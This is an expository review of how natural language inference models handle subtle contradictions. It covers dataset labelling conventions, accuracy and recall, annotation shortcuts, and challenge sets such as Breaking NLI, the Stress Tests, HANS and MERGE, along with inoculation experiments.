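# How well natural language inference models detect subtle contradictions: adversarial tests, adversarial training, model size and transfer between datasets

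## The task, the errors that matter and what a robustness test measures

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, affects the truth of another, the hypothesis. The premise is assumed to be true. The hypothesis is labelled entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true when the premise is, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, suppose the premise is "The museum bought the painting from a Dutch dealer in 1987". The hypothesis "The museum acquired a painting in the 1980s" is an entailment, and "The museum paid too much for the painting" is neutral. "The museum bought the painting from a Dutch dealer in 1978" is a contradiction, although it differs from the premise only in the order of two digits.

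Researchers long used NLI mainly to test language understanding. NLI models also work as detectors, which compare a claim, a summary or a chatbot's reply with a source text and flag whatever the source contradicts or fails to support. For a detector, the hypothesis with the wrong year is the worrying one, because it shares nearly all its words with the source. A hurried reader will miss the error, and so will a model that relies on shared words. A subtle contradiction is one like this, which rests on a single number, name, role or negation between texts that otherwise look alike.

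High scores on the standard tests are not enough to show that models can detect subtle contradictions. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that language models fine-tuned on an NLI dataset (trained further on its labelled examples) generally match people on test pairs from the same source, but that their performance declines quickly on pairs from other sources. However, the NLI experiments he cites date from 2019 to 2024 and rely heavily on BERT, a language model from 2018.

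### What counts as a contradiction

In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) count two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". They chose this standard over the stricter logical one, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true, because few everyday pairs meet the stricter one. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if there were two boats, but they are contradictory under the looser standard. The label depends on what a typical reader would conclude.

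That reader also assumes that both texts describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why this matters with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the label is neutral if they describe different ones. Neither policy works everywhere, because without the assumption only broad universal statements can contradict each other, and with it a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's sandwich.

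Readers use knowledge of the world to judge whether two reports describe the same event. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of President Kennedy's assassination, which happened only once, so a report that places it in Washington contradicts one that places it in Texas. Two reports of attacks on Iraqi army convoys that give different places and death tolls more likely describe separate attacks. A contradiction detector has to make the same judgement, which takes more than knowing what each word means.

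### Three datasets and their conventions

Bowman and colleagues dealt with the problem by tying both sentences to one scene. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), they showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus, which has 570,152 pairs spread evenly over the three labels. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which the dataset treats as correct. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and 2.0% had no majority.

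Photo captions are short and concrete, and contain little about time, belief or obligation. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method with more varied text. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data, so testers can report accuracy separately for these "matched" genres and for the "mismatched" ones absent from training. Labellers agreed with each other almost exactly as often as they had for SNLI.

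According to their statistics, only 1.6% of SNLI hypotheses and 1.2% of MultiNLI hypotheses differ from their premise by a single added, replaced or shuffled word. Workers asked to write a false statement tend to invent a new scene. In the premise of one SNLI pair, a man is inspecting a uniform, and in the hypothesis he is asleep. The low share of near-identical pairs matters for subtle contradictions because models trained on these corpora see few such pairs, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than two points of test accuracy.

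FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, comes closer to small edits. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked trained annotators to write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them in six ways: rephrase, negate, swap in something similar, swap in something dissimilar, make more specific, and make more general. Swapping in something similar, for instance, turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Barack Obama visited France". In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and marked each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. With the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis, these verdicts correspond to the three NLI labels.

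The kind of alteration does not determine the label. Obama could have visited both countries, and the FEVER guidelines allow for such possibilities. Under those guidelines, if a sentence calls Shakira a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. An SNLI worker, told to picture a single scene, would probably have called it a contradiction. The datasets therefore draw the line between neutral and contradiction in different places, and a model trained on one dataset still follows that dataset's convention when it is applied to the other.

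### Seven small differences

The pairs in this table are invented. Each assumes one event.

| Difference | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The bridge stayed open all winter. | The bridge stayed closed all winter. |
| Mutually exclusive noun | The instrument in the case is a viola. | The instrument in the case is a cello. |
| Negation | The committee approved the budget. | The committee did not approve the budget. |
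| Number | The ferry carried 340 passengers. | The ferry carried 430 passengers. |
| Date | The clinic opened on 4 March 2019. | The clinic opened on 4 May 2019. |
| Swapped roles | Mara lent Tom the car. | Tom lent Mara the car. |
| Swapped entity | The trial took place in Lyon. | The trial took place in Lille. |

Even the rows that look simple can be tricky to label. Under another FEVER rule, someone who won five Academy Awards also won three. By that reasoning, a ferry that carried 430 passengers also carried 340, so swapping the premise and hypothesis in the number pair removes the contradiction.

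Most of these types go back to de Marneffe and colleagues, who sorted contradictions by what produces them. The mutually exclusive nouns have a closer match in *Neural models for Factual Inconsistency Classification with Explanations* (2023), which has a class for words at the same level of a taxonomy, such as names of colours.

De Marneffe and colleagues gathered 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar text outside the test sets. Mismatched numbers and dates made up 29.0%, negation 17.6%, antonyms 9.2% and clashes of structure, which include swapped roles, only 3.1%. Another 21.4% were clashes of wording that take more than a one-word swap to produce, such as one text clearing a minister of wrongdoing and another accusing her. In the development set of a standard entailment benchmark of the time, by contrast, 8.8% of contradictions were numeric and 16.3% structural. The sample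 from outside the test sets is small and wasn't drawn systematically, but its high share of numeric mismatches makes sense because death tolls rise as news comes in and older reports stay online.

De Marneffe and colleagues called negation, antonyms and numbers the easy types, since a program can often spot them without understanding the whole sentence. Their 2008 system found five of seven numeric contradictions in development data and two of seven in test data. It also wrongly flagged a 32% rise in Nike's profit and a 12% rise in its orders as a contradiction. The hard part of detecting a numeric contradiction is determining whether two different numbers measure the same thing.

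### Two ways to miss, and how to count them

A model can miss a contradiction by labelling it entailment or by labelling it neutral. In fact-checking, the first error is usually worse, because a tool that labels a false claim as entailed has in effect certified it, and the claim is unlikely to get a second look. A neutral label means the tool found no evidence either way, which is unhelpful but leaves the question open. How much the difference matters depends on how the system uses the labels. A filter that rejects every summary sentence the source does not entail will still reject contradictions labelled neutral, but a dialogue system that reacts only to the contradiction label will catch neither error.

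Suppose a detector labels 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are contradictions:

| Correct label | Model: entailment | Model: neutral | Model: contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 480 | 15 | 5 | 500 |
| Neutral | 20 | 365 | 15 | 400 |
| Contradiction | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the model labels correctly, is (480 + 365 + 40) / 1,000 = 88.5%. Contradiction recall, the share of true contradictions that it finds, is only 40 / 100 = 40%. Precision, the share of its contradiction labels that are right, is 40 / (5 + 15 + 40) = 66.7%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 50%. The model labels more than half of the 60 missed contradictions as entailment, which is the worse kind of error.

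A model that never output "contradiction" but was otherwise the same would still score at least 84.5% accuracy. On a test set split evenly among the labels, like SNLI, the model in the table would score about 76%, so its weakness would be visible. But even on such a test set, a model can miss nearly all subtle contradictions and still have high contradiction recall if they are a small share of all contradictions.

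Precision depends on how common contradictions are. If the same detector ran with the same error rates on 10,000 pairs, only 100 of them contradictions, it would still find 40 but would raise 220 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 15%. De Marneffe and colleagues expected contradictions to be very rare in practice, so they built their system to flag them sparingly, accepting lower recall.

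### Answers without the premise

On several datasets, models that read only the hypothesis predict the label more accurately than guessing the most common label would, even though the label is supposed to describe a relation between two texts. On SNLI, that guess is right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the matched and mismatched parts of MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets. It beat the most-common-label guess on six, including SNLI, where it reached 69%.

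When asked to write a false statement, many workers used a negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, since a sleeping person can't be doing almost any of the activities shown in the photos. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The sample entailment in SNLI's instructions described two running dogs as animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment as a result.

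A surface cue like this is called a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The hypothesis-only result shows that the data contain shortcuts, but not that models given both texts use them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on shortcuts. The gap supports this conclusion, but some of it would appear even if the models used no shortcuts, because pairs with doubtful labels or unusual content are difficult both for the hypothesis-only classifier and for models that see both texts, and so are more likely to end up in the hard part.

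Filtering the training data does not easily fix the problem either, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses does not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three datasets written by language models. The classifiers transferred better between these datasets than to SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses written by different models have distinctive patterns in common.

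The negation shortcut makes a contradiction detector flag harmless sentences that contain "not" and miss contradictions that have no negation word. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) found both errors among 100 misclassified pairs. In 13 pairs, negation words led the model to wrongly predict contradiction, and in 5 it missed a contradiction that depended on antonyms.

Word overlap is another shortcut, and a more harmful one for detecting subtle contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. A model that learns this pattern will judge that "Mara lent Tom the car" entails "Tom lent Mara the car", because both sentences use the same words. HANS tests for this shortcut. It is a challenge set, which is a test set built to probe one suspected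 weakness.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A robustness test alters an input in a controlled way and checks whether the model's answer changes. Whether it should change depends on the edit. For example, the premise "The committee approved the budget in June" entails the hypothesis "The committee passed the budget in June". Replacing "passed" with "okayed" is a label-preserving edit, because the correct label is still entailment. Replacing the same word with "rejected" makes the correct label contradiction, so it is a label-changing edit.

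A model can fail by changing its answer when it should not (oversensitivity) or by keeping its answer when it should change (insensitivity). A test of one failure does not measure the other. A model that outputs "entailment" for every input never changes its answer on label-preserving edits, but it misses every contradiction. The meaning of a reported gain in robustness therefore depends on which edits were tested, and "robust" very often means only that the model's answers stayed the same under paraphrase. Insensitivity is the main concern for subtle contradictions, and training a model to ignore small changes of wording could plausibly increase insensitivity.

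All such tests also assume that the new labels are correct. The label for the "okayed" edit probably is. Swapping "viola" for "instrument" preserves an entailment in one direction and breaks it in the other, and the Shakira rule shows that whether a swapped nationality produces a contradiction depends on which guidelines apply. If an edited example is mislabeled, a model's correct answer counts as a failure.

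### Where people disagree

Some pairs have no single right label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. It used pairs on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. In one pair, the premise is that a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new labels split evenly between entailment and neutral. In other cases, the original label did not reflect what most people thought. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a woman is wearing headphones and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, but 93 of 100 people chose neutral.

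The new majority label differed from the old label for 25% of the contested SNLI pairs and 32% of the contested MultiNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. A model that always predicted the larger panel's majority label would therefore score only about 95% on MultiNLI's own labels, even if every label outside the contested pairs is correct. Models from 2020 were about 90% accurate where people agreed and about 50% accurate where people were most divided.

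The same thing turns up in the errors of a later model, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 of its MultiNLI predictions that counted as mistakes and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the premise says you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexation a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people who labelled it.

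However, disagreement between people does not explain all the remaining errors. On the contested MultiNLI pairs, Llama 3.1 405B matched the new majority label 69.7% of the time. When Nie and colleagues gave a sample of those pairs to a second panel of 100 people, its majority matched the first panel's on 86%. The majority label is therefore fairly predictable even when individuals disagree, and the model matched it less often than the second panel did.

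Contradiction is also the label people agree on most. On SNLI, Bowman and colleagues measured a Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. People may argue over what counts as a great idea, but they should agree that a summary contradicts its source if it dates a 1987 purchase to 1978. When both texts clearly refer to the same purchase, a detector's failure to catch the wrong year can hardly be blamed on a subjective label.

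## Test sets made by editing sentences: Breaking NLI, the Stress Tests, HANS and MERGE

Ordinary test sets contain few near-identical sentence pairs, so researchers who want to test whether a model detects a swapped name or a changed number have to make their own. The easiest way is to edit existing sentences, or fill in templates, using a rule that determines the correct label in advance. A program can then produce thousands of pairs that share one difficulty. But the pairs also share a pattern left by the rule, and a model may fail on that pattern, or learn it, for reasons that have little to do with the intended difficulty.

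### One word replaced: Breaking NLI

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built the test set in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* from premises in SNLI's training data. They made each hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing one word or short phrase. A synonym or a broader term should produce an entailment. An antonym, or a mutually exclusive word of the same kind, should produce a contradiction. For example, a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. This pair is a contradiction only under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, since a man could hold both instruments.

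Glockner and colleagues wanted the set to test only knowledge of how words relate, so they removed other difficulties. They used only replacement words that occur in SNLI's training data, and discarded edits that created an improbable phrase, such as turning Michael Jordan into Michael Syria. Three crowd workers then checked each pair by answering simple questions, such as whether the two sentences describe the same event. The resulting pairs are easier for people than SNLI's own test set, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

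Three neural networks trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on its test set, but only between 51.9% and 65.6% on Breaking NLI. Adding MultiNLI to the training data shrank the drops to between 11 and 19 points. A fourth model, KIM, lost only 5 points, from 88.6% to 83.5%. KIM is a version of ESIM, one of the other three, that adds information from WordNet, a database of synonyms, opposites and categories. ESIM lost 22 points. Since the two models are otherwise so similar, ESIM probably did worse mostly because it lacked word knowledge, not because it couldn't compare sentences.

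Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any of the models. Accuracy on this set is therefore close to contradiction recall, which makes the set useful for measuring missed contradictions but poor for measuring false alarms. Glockner and colleagues advise against using it for training or as the main test of a model.

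ESIM's scores varied enormously with the kind of word replaced:

| Replacement | Example | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | red, blue | 96.1% |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 75.5% |
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 70.4% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 35.9% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 25.4% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 21.0% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 3.3% |

The photo captions in the training data often mention colours but almost never planets. ESIM recognised 40.2% of contradictions between two words that had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training. It recognised 70.6% when the training data had one to four such examples of the pair, and 98.5% when it had a hundred or more. ESIM had apparently memorised that red excludes blue without learning the general principle that things of one kind tend to exclude each other. This way of learning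 is inefficient and fails for the words that matter in a news summary, such as countries and nationalities.

Mutually exclusive words are also hard because these models represented each word by a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which it appears, and "Mexico" and "Peru" appear in very similar contexts. Decomposable Attention, a model that matches up words in the two sentences and ignores their order, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the two words' representations were moderately similar, and 20.2% when they were nearly identical. ESIM scored 99.7% on synonyms, but Glockner and colleagues attribute such scores to the high word overlap between the sentences, which makes a model answer "entailment" whether or not it recognises the synonym.

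*Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) found the same narrowness by swapping words between premise and hypothesis. If one sentence describes a game at sunset and the other describes it at sunrise, the pair is still a contradiction after the two words are swapped. ESIM classified 93.3% of such swapped pairs correctly, but only 60% of those in which the two words appeared in an order absent from the training data. Other swaps change the label. Siblings on a footbridge must be on a bridge, but siblings on a bridge may not be on a footbridge, so swapping those words turns an entailment into a neutral pair. When swapping a broader and a narrower term changed the correct label, ESIM's accuracy was 31.5%.

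### Six Stress Tests built from a model's errors

Glockner and colleagues chose their target in advance, whereas Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from the mistakes of the best MultiNLI model of its type. Besides the negation and antonym errors already mentioned, they attributed 29% of the errors they examined to word overlap, 12% to missing world knowledge, 6% to ambiguity, 4% to numbers, and 3% each to unequal sentence length and faulty grammar or spelling. They found no visible cause for 26%. In one of the number errors, the model labelled a subtle contradiction as "entailment", although the premise reports a $200,000 grant to a legal aid service in Ohio and the hypothesis gives $900,000 and Missouri.

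They then wrote programs to produce test pairs for six of these causes. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models they tested. The same models averaged 70.5% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs from the genres seen in training.

| Test | Edit | Correct label | Average accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word with its antonym | Contradiction | 16.2% | 54 |
| Numbers | Change a quantity or add "more than" or "less than" | All three, equally often | 28.7% | 42 |
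| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Unchanged | 53.3% | 17 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Unchanged | 47.2% | 23 |
| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | Unchanged | 52.8% | 18 |
| Spelling | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | Unchanged | 61.6% | 9 |

The four tests at the bottom use label-preserving edits, and they reduced the models' performance far less than the antonym and number tests, which require a model to notice a small difference. These models were therefore worse at responding to meaningful changes than at ignoring irrelevant ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the number test takes its premises from algebra problems, which are unlike anything in MultiNLI.

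Every pair in the antonym test is a contradiction, so accuracy on it equals contradiction recall. The best model found 36.4% of the contradictions and the worst 6.3%. On average, about 86% of the errors were pairs wrongly labelled as entailment, as if "I hate the Cinderella story" followed from "I love the Cinderella story". The test's own labels are imperfect, which can explain some of the errors but far from all of them. When three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, a majority judged 86 of them to be contradictions.

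The number test uses sentences such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement". One entailed hypothesis is that he has less than 750 pounds. To make a contradiction, the program either changes the number or keeps it and puts "less than" or "more than" before it. To make a neutral pair, it swaps the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair, because knowing that Tim has less than 750 pounds doesn't settle whether he has 350. None of the six models did better than random guessing, which gets a third of the pairs right. Of the pairs that both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models on this test got wrong, 78.3% were wrongly labelled as entailment.

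In the negation test, models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added phrase made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. If the word "not" had misled them, they would have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues looked for such an increase and found none, so the test measured something other than negation. "Not" was only one of the five added words, and the other four seem to have caused most of the extra errors.

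### Same words, different meaning: HANS

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, tests the overlap shortcut directly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did not edit existing pairs. They generated new ones from templates in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They had three rules of thumb in mind that a model might follow:

| Heuristic | What a model following it takes to be entailed | Premise and hypothesis where it fails |
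|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

A model could easily pick up such rules from MultiNLI, whose training data contain 2,158 pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a separate shortcut about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

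For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic is right and five produce pairs where it is wrong. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis merely because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

Four models trained on MultiNLI scored between 93% and 100% on HANS pairs where the correct answer was entailment, but only between 1% and 16% where it was not, although guessing would get half right. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

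Some HANS sentences are difficult for people too. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, but crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the many who failed simple control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', don't follow the heuristics.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because McCoy and colleagues often found it unclear whether a pair was contradictory or neutral. For example, if the premise is that the judge helped the actor and the hypothesis is that the actor helped the judge, the label depends on whether the reader assumes that both describe the same act of helping. McCoy and colleagues therefore let models answer with any of the three usual labels and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

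A low HANS score therefore counts against a contradiction detector, because "entailment" is wrong whether the pair is neutral or a contradiction, and it is the more harmful way to miss a contradiction. A high score is much weaker evidence in the detector's favour. A model that answered "neutral" whenever the roles in a sentence were swapped would get full marks on those pairs without detecting a single contradiction. Many HANS pairs could not be contradictions anyway, since a premise that begins with "If the artist slept", for example, leaves open whether the artist slept.

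Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, had already tested swapped roles with all three labels. They took entailed hypotheses from SNLI, put them in the passive and swapped subject and object, which should give a contradiction. Three models got between 1% and 5% of these right. But many of the swapped sentences are silly ("a large umbrella uses a woman"), and a classifier trained on such examples could identify 96% of them without seeing the premise.

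Swapping names avoids this problem. One claim in FEVER is that Lois Lane's name comes from Lola Lane's, and the reversed claim, that Lola's comes from Lois's, sounds just as plausible. Before retraining, the three models got between 0% and 4% of such contradictions right. After retraining with added examples, the two models that use word order got 62% and 75% right, while Decomposable Attention, which cannot represent word order, got 14%. The test has 69 pairs, so these figures are rough, but it comes closer than HANS to measuring whether a model catches the swapped-role errors that a contradiction detector needs to catch.

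### Inoculation: was the data or the model at fault?

A low score on a challenge set can mean that the training data lacked examples of that kind, or that the model is unable to handle them. More data would fix only the first problem. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes telling the two apart by taking a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tuning it on a small number of challenge examples, and testing it again on unseen examples from both sets.

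If the model now does well on both test sets, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score moves, the weakness lies in the model, which cannot adapt even with some exposure. If accuracy on the original test set falls, that suggests the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or because a shortcut works in only one of them.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the Stress Tests, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention. On the word-overlap and negation tests, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed high. On the spelling and length tests, fine-tuning barely helped. A version of ESIM that also read individual letters did no better on the spelling test, which suggests that the main problem was not that ESIM treats misspelled words as unknown.

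On the number test, ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. A model is very unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences, so Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation. They found three rules that give the correct label for 82% of the pairs by checking only whether "more than" or "less than" appears, and in which sentence. A model can therefore do well on this test without comparing any numbers. The original low scores still count against the models, which had no chance to learn the rules, but a high score from a model that has trained on such pairs is almost no evidence that it can detect a wrong number.

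They left out the antonym test because it contains only contradictions, so a model fine-tuned on it would learn to answer "contradiction" every time. Fine-tuning on Breaking NLI, which is 87% contradictions, would presumably cause much the same problem.

Even the favourable outcome should be read cautiously, because the fine-tuning examples and the test examples contain the same added phrase. Naik and colleagues had earlier added a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" attached and retrained a simple network. It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, almost as high as its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", the score fell to 49.0%, which suggests the network had learned to ignore only the first phrase. Inoculation may therefore correctly identify a gap in the training data and still leave the model unable to ignore other irrelevant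 phrases.

McCoy and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment, adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training data. BERT then scored close to 100% on HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. To check whether it had merely memorised the templates, they withheld some of them from training. BERT still got every pair with exchanged subject and object right when that template was withheld. But when they withheld the passive sentences that were entailments, it got all of those wrong. Many passives that were non-entailments remained in the training data, and BERT had probably learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. BERT was evidently able to represent who did what to whom, but training on MultiNLI alone had done little to make it use that ability. The extra examples made it do so, but they also taught it some new shortcuts.

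*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same side effect as in the number test when it tried inoculation on NLI with tables as premises, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered pairs but reduced it on the original tests.

### Are such tests fair?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to building benchmarks from examples that current models get wrong. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up entirely of its own errors, so a low score on such a benchmark is little evidence of its ability. A new model can also score higher than the model used to select the examples just by making different errors, even if it makes as many overall. The selection also removes whatever the older model already handles correctly, so the benchmark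 no longer covers the whole task.

Bowman and Dahl's main argument mostly doesn't apply to the sets described so far. Glockner, McCoy and their colleagues did not pick pairs because a model had failed on them. One model's errors inspired the Stress Tests, but a program then generated the pairs without checking whether any model got them wrong. Bowman and Dahl say that sets like the Stress Tests can help diagnose particular failures, but they reject using expert-designed sets to measure general progress, because the experts' favourite phenomena may be a poor guide to what the task requires.

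A related and valid complaint is that the edits may disrupt more than they are meant to. People don't normally end sentences with "and true is true", so a model that fails on the phrase might still handle anything a person would write. The negation test's failure to isolate negation shows that this concern is real. Breaking NLI and HANS use more natural sentences, but they remove the usual link between word overlap and entailment. They do this deliberately, because a detector of subtle contradictions has to work without that link. However, a low score cannot show whether a model would also fail on milder changes.

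### Gentle edits: MERGE

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) set out to make a challenge set as easy for models as possible. They start from an existing pair, which they call the seed, and replace a word that occurs in both premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both. In one SNLI contradiction, the premise describes a man holding up some meat in a commercial kitchen, and the hypothesis describes a woman doing so. Replacing "commercial" with "detached" in both sentences keeps the contradiction between "man" and "woman". The label, reasoning, grammar and word overlap all stay the same.

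The replacements come from masked language models, which are trained to fill in a hidden word. Each model proposes 200 candidates for a noun, verb or adjective, and a candidate has to pass several filters:

- The model that proposes the word must consider it at least as probable in that position as the original. Only 10–30% of candidates survive this step.
- It must belong to the same word class as the original.
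- It must not already occur in the sentence. If two poodles and a boy are swimming, the hypothesis that only one boy is swimming is an entailment, but changing "boy" to "poodle" throughout would make it a contradiction.
- It must fit both the premise and the hypothesis, including every place where the original word occurs.

Zgreabăn and colleagues kept only seeds with at least 20 variants, which left 2,222 from SNLI and 3,663 and 4,016 from the matched and mismatched parts of MultiNLI. In a final manual check of 100 variants per dataset, 91% of the SNLI variants and at least 98% of the MultiNLI ones were fluent. All the variants checked preserved the reasoning of their seeds, a much better record than the antonym test's.

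MERGE scores models by seed-variant accuracy, the share of seeds for which a model labels at least a given proportion of the variants correctly. Suppose the kitchen contradiction has 20 variants and a model labels 13 of them "contradiction". Ordinary accuracy counts 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Seed-variant accuracy gives the whole group a single result, based on the share 13 / 20 = 65%. The seed counts as correct at a threshold of 50%, which requires 10 correct variants, but as wrong at 80%, which requires 16.

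MERGE tested 17 fine-tuned models and two prompted language models. Ordinary accuracy on the variants was close to accuracy on the seeds, so the gentle edits did not cause the large drops seen on Breaking NLI or HANS. The seed-variant scores looked worse. Most models matched their seed accuracy only up to a threshold of about 50%, and no model matched it above 58% on any dataset. At thresholds of 60% and higher, the shortfall from seed accuracy was statistically significant on all three datasets.

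The 50% figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. With 20 variants there are 20 possible thresholds (5%, 10% and so on), and a seed with 13 correct variants passes at 13 of them and fails at 7. Averaged over all thresholds, seed-variant accuracy therefore equals ordinary accuracy on the variants. That average was close to seed accuracy, and seed-variant accuracy can only fall as the threshold rises, so the two must cross at some point unless a model gets each seed's variants either all right or all wrong. They can cross near 50% whether a model gets only some of the variants right for 2% of seeds or for half of them. The drop in scores at strict thresholds is better evidence of inconsistency, and it was especially steep for the two language models.

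Those two models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, both from 2024. Zgreabăn and colleagues tested them on 500 seeds per dataset, with six worked examples in the prompt. The two models were generally less accurate than the fine-tuned models, even on the original pairs. Their results are weak evidence about the much larger models in use in 2026.

Verbs were the hardest words to replace overall, followed by nouns and then adjectives, although nouns were harder than verbs on SNLI at strict thresholds. The choice of language model used to propose replacements made little difference, even when that model shared its architecture with the model under test. This suggests that the test does not give much unfair advantage to models similar to the one that proposed the replacements.

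MERGE answers the complaint about disruption fairly well. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis still gets 57% of the SNLI variants and 51% of the MultiNLI variants right, so the familiar shortcuts remain available and their loss cannot explain the models' inconsistency. When Zgreabăn and colleagues relaxed the filters, scores generally dropped further, which supports their claim that the filtered variants are the easier ones. But ordinary accuracy stayed stable, which gives the complaint some support. Much of the drop on the older test sets probably came from removing shortcuts rather than simply from changing a sentence.

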